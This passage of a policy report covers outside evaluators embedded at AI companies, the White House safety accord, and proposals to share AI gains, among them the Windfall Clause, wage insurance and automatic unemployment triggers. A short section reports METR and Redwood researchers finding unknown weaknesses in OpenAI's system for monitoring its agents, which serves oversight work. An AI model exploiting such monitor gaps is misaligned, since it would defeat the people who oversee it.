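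The companies reasonably fear that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Under one proposal, company employees would observe the evaluators at work, which could make other staff reluctant to speak openly. METR has asked for private interviews. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

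In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. A CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reports that two of them say they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who saw their colleagues dismissed may now tell evaluators less.

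Nobody has settled who should pay for embedded evaluation. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, while non-profits in its pilot projects would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits from the companies. METR can afford this because it relies on donors, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

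A company's other business with its evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. Faculty's parent, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no such ties. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay friendly with a client that might one day buy it.

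The evaluators have still produced useful work since September. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In a project published on 22 October, METR also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. In three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI now has a chance to fix them before a model exploits them.

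### METR's August inquiry at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good test of how independent an invited evaluator can be. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August 2026. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided more data after the investigators pointed out gaps in what they had seen.

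METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators had six days to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they used the credits to give much of the work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The AI model they used belonged to the same family as one of the models under investigation, according to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. It might have shared some of that model's blind spots, or been too lenient about behaviour like its own.

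METR's reliance on OpenAI for access is probably a more serious threat to its independence than the $400,000 in credits. METR could have bought the credits itself, since they equal about 0.6 per cent of the $71 million it had recently raised, though a smaller evaluator might not have been able to. But METR could not have entered OpenAI's offices or obtained the transcripts without the company's agreement, however much money it had.

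OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and excluded its own investigation and its plans for repairs from the inquiry. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their main conclusions. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would relieve this pressure, but the $71 million does not, because METR will still need permission the next time.

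According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires that outside researchers be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A company could grant all of this voluntarily, but it is most likely to refuse when the results would be embarrassing.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies had a joint safety body before the accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a few days after making their first voluntary commitments to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so the Forum then included all of the accord's six signatories except xAI and Nvidia.

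The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous models. Its founders and philanthropic donors also created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Companies can cooperate on this fairly easily because each benefits from early warnings without having to give up a product.

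Unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, the Forum does not inspect its members or grade them in front of one another. The accord could give it a larger role. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could do this through the Forum if xAI and Nvidia joined. If every company used the same minimum standards, auditors could also compare the companies, as INPO compares nuclear plants.

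### Speed, expertise and a first step

The best argument for the accord is that the companies could start immediately. California took more than 18 months to pass SB 813, while the signatories gave themselves three months to hire auditors. Promising to hire an auditor of one's own choice is a much smaller task than writing rules for a whole industry, but an imperfect audit in January could still find a fault that would otherwise remain until 2028.

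The companies' expertise is another advantage, because few outsiders understand how they train and monitor their models. In August, the METR team relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and collect data, and a government inspector would have needed the same help. This is a good reason to involve the companies, but not to let them set the limits of the inquiry. Bank regulators also depend on information from banks, but they still decide what to examine.

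Some supporters see the accord as a first step. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step. The audits could train more evaluators and show what access they need, and Congress could use that experience if it takes up the federal bills on licensed verifiers. But politicians can use a voluntary scheme as an excuse not to legislate. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so he seems to regard the accord as a substitute for a law.

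### Penalties, auditors and the next president

Critics object that the accord has no penalty for breaking it. This is a serious problem, because the companies kept only about half of their 2023 promises. The Federal Trade Commission's power over broken public promises also covers the accord, which may put a little pressure on the companies. But Ferguson, the commission's chairman, may be reluctant to use that power against companies that Trump has praised for policing themselves.

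Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, may help more. It lets shareholders sue directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee responsible for food safety. Members of an AI company's safety committee would risk a similar lawsuit if they received a clear warning from the auditor and did nothing. But damages in these cases normally go to the company, and a board that openly chose weak controls would be hard to sue.

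The companies' freedom to choose their auditors may be the accord's worst flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly picked respected evaluators, and METR has been willing to publish its own doubts, which suggests that an evaluator chosen by a company can be honest. But a company could still replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one, as banks could with rating agencies. Companies could partly remedy this by announcing when they change auditors and letting the departing auditor explain why, which would cost almost nothing and would not require a law.

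Finally, the next president could drop the accord without repealing anything. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the accord has less legal standing than an executive order. The signatories promised to keep the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and companies whose customers or investors care about safety may keep that promise. For the others, laws such as the Illinois audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028, are a better safeguard because a new president alone could not cancel them.

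## Charities and task forces for the economic transition

The White House accord deals with safety and contains no promise about money. If AI makes its developers extremely rich while other people lose their jobs, somebody will have to decide how much of the gain to share and how. Researchers, charities and a privately run task force have been working on this, and AI companies are paying for much of the work.

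### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out an early plan in which an AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached roughly 1 per cent of world output. It would sign with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good. The company would sign while such profits still looked unlikely, when the promise cost it almost nothing.

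The amount owed would depend on the company's profit before tax, measured as a share of that year's world output. The brackets work like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
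| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD estimates that world output will be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of the profit.

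The company always keeps more when it earns more, so it has no reason to hold its profits just below a threshold. The 1 per cent bracket would start the payments early and keep them small. A company that had already been paying would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

In 2018, no technology company earned enough to owe anything under these rates, but Google's parent, Alphabet, would have owed a few hundred million dollars for 2025, when it earned more than $150 billion before tax. World output is now about $117 trillion, so the second bracket starts at about $117 billion. A developer that made a loss would owe nothing, even if its shares were worth a trillion dollars, so its owners could become very rich years before the clause cost them anything.

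No company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign one to please customers, governments and staff. They cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. That effect seems weak among AI researchers, whom companies now recruit with very large pay packages.

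O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company directors could lawfully sign because a windfall was improbable, which kept the expected cost of the promise low. As huge profits become more likely, that cost rises and directors have more reason to refuse, so signing would have been easiest in 2020.

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova calls the original clause "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues had partly addressed this by suggesting that the contract cover a company's subsidiaries and require a single set of accounts. But a company could still spend its would-be profits on research and expansion. Many workers could also lose their jobs without any one company reaching the 1 per cent threshold, and those workers would then receive little or nothing under the clause.

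### From a global fund to advising governments

O'Keefe and colleagues left open who should receive the money, though their appendix sketched three distribution systems, one called the Windfall Trust. The Future of Life Institute later began designing a fund with that name. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with everyone entitled to a share. It would start with a small portion of the wealth from AI, invest it, and pay out the income, first to the poorest people and eventually as a minimum income for everyone.

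Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, discusses three possible sources of money. The fund could acquire shares in AI companies, although nobody knows which companies will make the profits. AI developers could require businesses that replace many workers to pay into the fund in return for access to the best models, but this would fail if one developer sold access without that condition. Governments could also tax the gains and give the fund part of the revenue, but they would have to agree with each other.

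Yelizarova looks at two existing funds that make such payments. Alaska usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenue, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. She wants a global fund to give people a similarly firm legal claim.

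Governance is the least developed part. Both the institute and Yelizarova say the fund needs a governance framework, but the main questions are still open, such as who would appoint the managers and which court would hear a complaint. O'Keefe and colleagues had wanted any distributor to be safe from improper influence and acceptable to AI companies, two aims that could easily conflict.

The sums would also have to be very large. The $488 billion from the earlier example comes to about $49 each for the roughly 10 billion people expected in 2060. If only the poorest 800 million received it, they would get about $610 each, which is a good argument for starting with them. Paying today's 8.2 billion people $1 a day would cost about $3 trillion a year. To cover that from investment income alone, a fund earning 4 per cent would need about $75 trillion, more than 35 times the size of Norway's sovereign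 wealth fund, the largest in the world.

The Future of Life Institute began turning the project into a separate charity, Windfall, in late 2024. The charity's work has since changed, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. Brown, Windfall's chief executive, previously ran the Centre for Public Impact, which works on improving government.

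The charity does not seem to have explained the change publicly, but it probably made the change because the fund had no committed source of money and governments had no plan of their own. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* mostly emphasizes the lack of a plan. A small charity could also affect far more money by helping a finance ministry design a tax than by raising money itself.

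Another reason to prepare drafts, Yelizarova argues, is that governments usually create welfare systems after a breakdown, so a proposal has its best chance if it is ready when the crisis comes. One of her examples is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where 44 countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The main drafts were more than two years old by then, which supports her point. But they were the work of British and American treasury officials, who worked for governments that would have to carry them out. An outside charity's draft would still need someone in government to adopt it.

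So far, the charity has produced the Policy Atlas, a catalogue of policy proposals for situations ranging from sudden job losses to a permanent fall in demand for human labour. It has also published essays and organised working groups on economic policy. It plans to expand these groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to add an international one. The list does not include Africa or South Asia. Yelizarova had worried most about countries that are badly exposed to AI but have little tax revenue, and a global fund could have paid people in those countries directly.

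### OpenAI's two sets of grants

In May 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to economic work. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, divides this work into three areas.

The first area is measurement. The foundation wants to know whether the value AI creates goes to workers, customers, company owners or governments. Income statistics can miss some of this value. If a free chatbot gives someone good legal advice, that person is better off but has no more income. The programme would also pay for studies in poorer countries, where labour statistics are often limited.

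The second area is help for workers and communities during the disruption, including job-search assistance, easier access to unemployment insurance and wider use of wage insurance. Siddarth and Zaremba accept that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed. They also want to strengthen the public agencies that would deliver the help.

The third area covers a future in which wages no longer provide most people's income. The foundation would fund detailed designs and trials of taxes on capital, public wealth funds and ways to give people a lasting share of economic growth. Some of these ideas could cost OpenAI a lot of money.

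Siddarth and Zaremba named no recipients and expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. The $250 million commitment is large for a charity, but it was only about 0.2 per cent of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion after the company restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI itself runs a much smaller programme for policy research. On 17 August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects chosen from more than 400 applicants. The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. They last six months and will report in 2027.

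The Windfall Trust received a grant for its working groups. Another went to a commission on AI and the American workforce, run by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Urban Institute. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise public revenue if AI shrinks the share of income that comes from wages. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" for people whose whole occupation is changing. Several other grants, such as one for organising hospital records in Brazil, have little to do with jobs.

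### The SCSP–Nvidia task force

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank founded in 2021 by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In October 2025, it announced a task force with Nvidia on AI and work. SCSP's *AI & The Future of Work* lists four chairs: Republican senator Mike Rounds, Democratic senator Mark Warner, Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky and SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari. The seven other members include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Chan Park of OpenAI, and none of the eleven represents a trade union.

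The group first met in March 2026 and published preliminary findings in May. The final report came out at the start of December, though AIwire (2025) had given October as the date. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* contains ten findings and 19 recommendations. The task force found no mass unemployment caused by AI. Hiring for entry-level jobs had stalled in some fields, but the cause was disputed. The task force also pointed out that AI may change the tasks within jobs long before it changes the number of jobs, so total employment could look healthy while the work changed a great deal.

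The single recommendation on data is therefore one of the most useful. The Department of Labor would lead a partnership to combine information from companies, states and colleges, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would run it. Figures on workers' use of AI quickly go out of date. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* notes that SCSP cited a May paper in which about 45 per cent of workers used generative AI, while an August update put the figure at 40.5 per cent.

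Three recommendations would widen access to AI, partly through subsidised accounts for students and small businesses. Six concern education. The other nine cover workers and the sharing of gains, and include paid residencies for people starting their careers, help with moving for work, training accounts that workers keep when they change jobs, and support tied to labour-market triggers.

The task force also proposes an AI Prosperity Fund to pay for training and job transitions. According to EconoTimes, the report lists existing training budgets, the AI sector and other government revenue as possible sources of money, but does not specify which to use or how much to raise. The source matters because a levy on AI companies would share their gains, while drawing on existing training budgets would mostly move money between workers.

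The task force wants policymakers to "design or implement" its proposals, ideally within 12 to 24 months. The urgency is sensible, but the target is loose, because a government that had only drafted the policies after two years could claim to have met it. None of the proposals is law or has confirmed government funding.

### A workshop and a four-sentence statement

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, and its members now include campaign groups and universities. It held a two-day workshop with the Windfall Trust in Washington in July 2026. About a third of the 46 participants had ties to industry, and most of the others came from trade unions or civil society organisations.

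Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes two imagined versions of 2030 that the participants worked with. In the slow version, AI improves less quickly and mainly affects office work. People work fewer hours than they want or move between short contracts, but unemployment stays low enough for politicians to ignore. In the fast version, AI and robots eliminate jobs faster than new ones appear. The participants looked for measures worth starting in 2026 in either case.

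Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the better-supported ideas in the American discussions included higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and training through community colleges. Participants also liked the idea of expanding Medicare and Social Security so that fewer services depend on having a job, because in the fast scenario there might be no time to build a new programme. In the discussions about other countries, participants wanted AI models trained on local data and in local languages, and they were wary of financing the transition with loans to countries already deep in debt.

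Some groups wanted triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically, while others doubted that governments would agree to this before a crisis. Many participants also worried that their proposals might be too small for the fast version. That worry seems fair, since better community colleges would not help much if most of the jobs they train people for disappeared. The full recommendations were due by the end of the year, which leaves almost no time to start on them in 2026.

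The economists' statement "We Must Act Now" came out two weeks before the workshop. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the statement's organisers as Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR. The statement is four sentences long, according to Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*. The first sentence says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and the last calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI.

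The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* notes that the statement proposes no specific policies or timetable. This helped people with very different forecasts to sign it. Korinek warns of very rapid change, while Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years, and he wants to redirect the technology to help workers. Their agreement shows that concern is widespread among economists, but it gives ministers no specific measures to legislate. The number of signatures still grew quickly, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that it was approaching 2,000.

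### Advice paid for by AI companies

Companies that stand to profit from the disruption are paying for much of the advice on how to handle it. OpenAI helped fund the Windfall Clause research, and the report gives an OpenAI contact address for O'Keefe. OpenAI now funds the Windfall Trust, and one of its employees sat on the SCSP task force, which Nvidia co-sponsored. The signatories of the economists' statement include OpenAI's finance chief and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. Lichtenberg (2026) also lists the chief economists of both companies as signatories.

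The groups also share people. Brynjolfsson helped organise the statement and was on the SCSP task force. Raimondo was also on the task force and signed the statement, and she co-chairs the workforce commission that received an OpenAI grant. Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* shows that the commission is inviting more money from companies and philanthropists. Agreement among these groups should therefore count for less than if they were unconnected.

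Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may support sharing their wealth partly as insurance against regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues saw a similar effect as an advantage of the Windfall Clause, which they thought might make governments less likely to tax signatories heavily or seize their assets. If so, a voluntary gift could replace a larger compulsory payment.

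Some of the advice is consistent with the sponsors' interests. The SCSP task force was fairly specific about expanding access to AI, which would bring customers to OpenAI and Nvidia, but vague about whether the AI sector should pay for the Prosperity Fund. Two of OpenAI's grants are for work on a "Right to AI", which could also increase demand for its products. This does not prove that anyone changed their conclusions to suit the sponsors. Cheap access could help a small business, and a task force with two senators from opposing parties might have avoided the tax question anyway.

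However, OpenAI is paying the Tax Foundation to study new sources of revenue, and taxes on AI wealth did well at a workshop where a third of the participants had industry ties. But funding a study of a tax is easier than supporting the tax in Congress. Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's president helped launch, started with at least 50 times the value of OpenAI's policy grants, including the credits.

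Bias would be hardest to notice in the ideas that get dropped. At the workshop, some Americans opposed letting the government take stakes in AI companies, and participants in the global discussions rejected a pause in the use of AI agents more strongly than any other idea. Participants had reasonable arguments, for instance that risks are better dealt with before release. But the workshop's confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from learning whether the opposition came mainly from industry.

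The usual defence is that nobody else funds this work so quickly, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI promised its grants in April and awarded them in August, whereas the US National Science Foundation aims to answer applicants within about six months. The SCSP task force took 13 months from announcement to final report. The closest official comparison is the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired and Bajraktari ran. It delivered its final report 31 months after Congress created it in August 2018, although it had a much broader subject and worked through the pandemic.

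The claim that nobody else funds this work is exaggerated. The European Research Council, which spends public money, helped fund the Windfall Clause research, and the Windfall Trust began at an advocacy group whose largest gift came from a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The sums are also small. Any rich country could find $1 million for policy research in a single ministry's budget, so company funding is needed only as long as governments choose not to spend the money.

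Until they do, rejecting the companies' money would probably mean less research, and a badly timed tax or benefit could do far more harm than a slightly biased report. A company could reduce the conflict of interest by letting an independent panel choose the projects and by giving the money irrevocably, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. It could also fund two rival teams to study the same question, so that readers can see where their answers differ.

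### Taxes, records and monthly payments

None of these bodies can levy a tax. They can ask companies to share their gains, but the Windfall Clause has gone six years without a known signatory. A government has more leverage; US officials, for example, could offer companies something in return, such as contracts or permits, or ask Congress for a law. Chen (2026), in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, reports that senior American officials have considered taking stakes in leading AI companies and using the proceeds to pay the public. This was still only an idea in June 2026, and it would tie the government's income to the share prices of companies it may need to regulate.

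They also cannot make companies hand over data. Partnership on AI notes that American employers attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to AI in the first half of 2026, nearly double the number for all of 2025. Some employers may have used AI as an excuse to cut staff they had over-hired during the pandemic. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what work the dismissed employees did and whether software now does it, but companies can decline to tell them.

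The US government is itself starting with voluntary reporting. Its *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 organisations that have promised to share data with the Department of Labor, including Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SCSP, but not Anthropic. These organisations can decide what to send, and firms with embarrassing figures are the least likely to send everything. Governments could instead use the wage reports that employers must already file every quarter for unemployment insurance, which cover more than 95 per cent of American jobs. Most states do not collect workers' occupations in these reports, but a legislature could require employers to include them.

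The OpenAI Foundation is even less able to pay benefits to a whole country. If it spent its entire $250 million on unemployment benefits at $480 a week, close to the recent American average, it could support about 20,000 people for 26 weeks. During the pandemic, American unemployment programmes paid almost $900 billion, around 3,500 times as much.

A charity would also have to find the people it wanted to pay. GiveDirectly, which specialises in cash transfers, sent $1,000 to well over 100,000 American households during the pandemic. The US Treasury had made about 160 million relief payments by early June 2020, about ten weeks after Congress authorised them, largely because it already had tax records and many people's bank details.

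## Worker support that starts automatically

The US Treasury paid people quickly in 2020, but only after Congress had voted. Congress also had to guess when the help should stop. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, when the unemployment rate was still 10.2 per cent. Legislators then argued until late December over a replacement, which came to $300 a week. If the law had tied the supplement to the unemployment rate, the payments would have continued without another vote.

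### Deciding before the shock

An automatic scheme needs a trigger, a payment and a source of money, all fixed in law before people lose their jobs. Canada's unemployment insurance partly works this way. When unemployment rises in one of the country's 62 insurance regions, people there need fewer hours of past work to qualify and can collect benefits for longer, up to 45 weeks. Parliament does not have to act. But the formula did not help with the volume of claims in 2020, and the government had to launch a separate, simpler payment.

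Funding is the easiest part of a scheme to neglect. Taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, so large job losses could also cut a scheme's funding. A fund built up in good years would help, but the federal unemployment tax has applied to only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay since 1983. California uses the same limit for its own tax, and in 2025 it still owed the federal government about $20 billion for benefits it had paid during the pandemic.

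Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has proposed an "AI Dividend", described in Semafor's *Debatable*, that would send payments to Americans when economic triggers were met. Government stakes in frontier developers and a tax on AI usage would fund it. Revenue from the usage tax should grow as AI replaces more labour, so it suits this risk better than a tax on wages.

### Transition insurance and one worker's payment

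In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings Institution, 2026), the economist Robert Litan proposes insuring workers against disruption from AI. A plan he wrote with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren in 2005 shows how one form of this, wage insurance, works. It would have covered people who lost a job they had held for at least two years. If their next job paid less, the scheme would have made up half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 a year. The estimated cost was about $25 a year for each American worker.

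Suppose a 55-year-old bookkeeper earning $60,000 loses her job to software and finds another that pays $44,000. The 2005 plan would pay her half of the $16,000 difference, or $8,000 a year, for two years. During that time her total income would be $52,000 a year, about 87 per cent of what she used to earn.

The wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also covered half the loss, but it paid at most $10,000 in total. The bookkeeper would reach that limit after 15 months. She would get nothing if she were under 50 or if her new job paid more than $50,000.

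Litan calls his 2026 plan affordable, but the cost of wage insurance depends on how many people claim it. If AI pushed two million people a year into lower-paid work and each received $8,000 a year for two years, the program would eventually cost $32 billion a year. That is about $200 for each American worker, several times the 2005 estimate even after adjusting for inflation. Wage insurance also pays nothing until a worker finds a new job, so it would do little if there were no longer enough jobs.

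The evidence on wage insurance is fairly good for the United States. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) discusses a study of TAA's version that compared workers on either side of the age limit. In that study, the insurance raised both employment and total earnings, and it seems to have paid for itself because people spent less time on benefits and paid more tax. Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker results, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own case for wage insurance.

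### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework for the United States, released in June 2026, uses the unemployment rate as the main signal for stronger measures because the figure is familiar and regularly published.

| Unemployment rate | Main measure | Other measures | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | An investment account for every American | Wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that retrain staff | Mainly government; the accounts could also receive shares in AI companies |
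| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically | Help for badly affected industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out | No dedicated source |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, moving towards the same amount for everyone | Possibly a basic income or wealth fund, more paid work in care and teaching | Possibly taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

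Anthropic wants the first set of measures to begin now, so they need no trigger. The investment accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. The government already puts $1,000 into accounts for newborn children, which would be worth about $2,400 after 18 years at a real return of 5 per cent. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

The framework is less automatic than the table might suggest, because Anthropic doesn't specify how long unemployment would have to stay at 10 per cent or when the extra support would stop. The highest threshold is also tied to a past peak in unemployment rather than a fixed percentage, and that peak depends on the data used. The official monthly series, which starts in 1948, peaked at 14.8 per cent in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25 per cent. Politicians could still be arguing over which peak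 to use when millions of people are out of work.

Anthropic would also support rules that make firms replace workers more slowly if unemployment reached around 10 per cent, as long as the rules applied to every firm. Unemployment was 4.3 per cent when the framework came out, according to Fortune (2026), so almost ten million more people would have to be out of work first. That is late for a company that sells the technology to accept limits on its use.

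Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out that the government would ultimately pay for most of this. Anthropic says it is ready to pay its fair share, but it has not promised the public any of its stock. The framework acknowledges that some measures that make sense in a temporary shock tie people's income more closely to having a job, which could do harm if there were permanently fewer jobs. Anthropic therefore expects to phase out some of its earlier measures if conditions get much worse. But it would make wage insurance more generous at that stage, even though that also depends on having a job.

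### Livelihood insurance

A person can lose much of their income without being laid off. A freelance translator, for example, may still have clients but earn half as much per page. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, will prototype "livelihood insurance" for such cases. Broad changes in an occupation would trigger it, so the translator would not have to prove that AI had caused her loss. The insurance is part of a larger design in which benefits such as health cover and pensions would follow people between forms of work. OpenAI is funding the project, which will also identify the legal and technical changes needed to run the scheme.

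Somebody would have to decide what counts as a broad change. The most detailed American statistics on pay and employment by occupation combine three years of survey responses, so they would show a sudden collapse late and understate it. The monthly household survey is quicker but includes very few translators. Listing in advance the occupations most exposed to AI would not solve this, because Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that measures of exposure disagree and that the most exposed occupations may change as AI improves.

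### How the existing schemes performed

The US already has an automatic scheme called Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970. It adds 13 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high enough, on top of the 26-week maximum in most states. Every state must pay the extra weeks when its insured unemployment rate, which counts only people receiving regular benefits, averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

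Both parts of the test cause problems. Only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, according to *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. If that share stayed the same, a state's unemployment rate would have to reach roughly 20 per cent before the insured rate reached 5. The share usually rises in a recession because more of the unemployed have just been laid off, so the real threshold is lower but still high. The comparison with earlier years can also end support too soon, because it would treat a permanent loss of jobs as a return to normal. If a state's insured rate stayed at 5.5 per cent for more than two years, it would have to rise to 6.6 per cent to pass the test again.

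States can adopt a better test based on total unemployment, but most have not done so permanently, probably because they normally pay half the cost. Many used it after 2009, when Congress temporarily paid the full cost. Congress had also created a separate emergency programme in 2008, and unemployed people in some states could eventually collect benefits for up to 99 weeks. Congress therefore still had to vote on emergency measures, which the automatic scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

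Solon and Gramm object in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such support has failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The evidence on longer unemployment benefits is more reassuring. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis studied states that got longer benefits than they should have because of errors in early unemployment figures, and concluded that all the extensions after 2008 raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. But jobs were scarce then, and support that lasted for many years might discourage work more.

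TAA's record supports the critics better. It offered training and longer income support to people who lost their jobs because of imports, but it reached few of them. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American regions between 1990 and 2007. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 per person. TAA accounted for 23 cents of that increase, while disability benefits rose by more than $8.

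Evaluations disagree about whether TAA helped the people it did reach. A study for the Department of Labor found that participants were earning less than similar workers after four years, and estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Benjamin Hyman later made use of differences between government investigators, some of whom approved more applications than others, so approval depended partly on luck. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman's method is more convincing because participants in the earlier study may have had worse prospects to begin with than the workers they were compared with.

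During the pandemic, states took an average of 25 days after the law passed to start paying the $600 supplement, and 38 days to start paying self-employed and gig workers, who had not been eligible before. They took 50 days to start paying people whose regular benefits had run out. Congress had chosen a flat $600 largely because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. As a result, about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of everything paid out.

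### Finding a signal that moves early enough

The table compares four possible triggers in a scenario where unemployment starts at 4.3 per cent and rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, about as fast as in 2008 and 2009.

| Trigger | Condition | Month in which it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Three-month average at least 0.5 points above its low of the past year | 3 |
| Extended Benefits, optional test | Three-month average of at least 6.5%, and at least 10% higher than in either of the previous two years | 9 |
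| Extended Benefits, 20 weeks instead of 13 | Three-month average of at least 8%, with the same comparison | 14 |
| Anthropic's middle level | About 10% | 19 |

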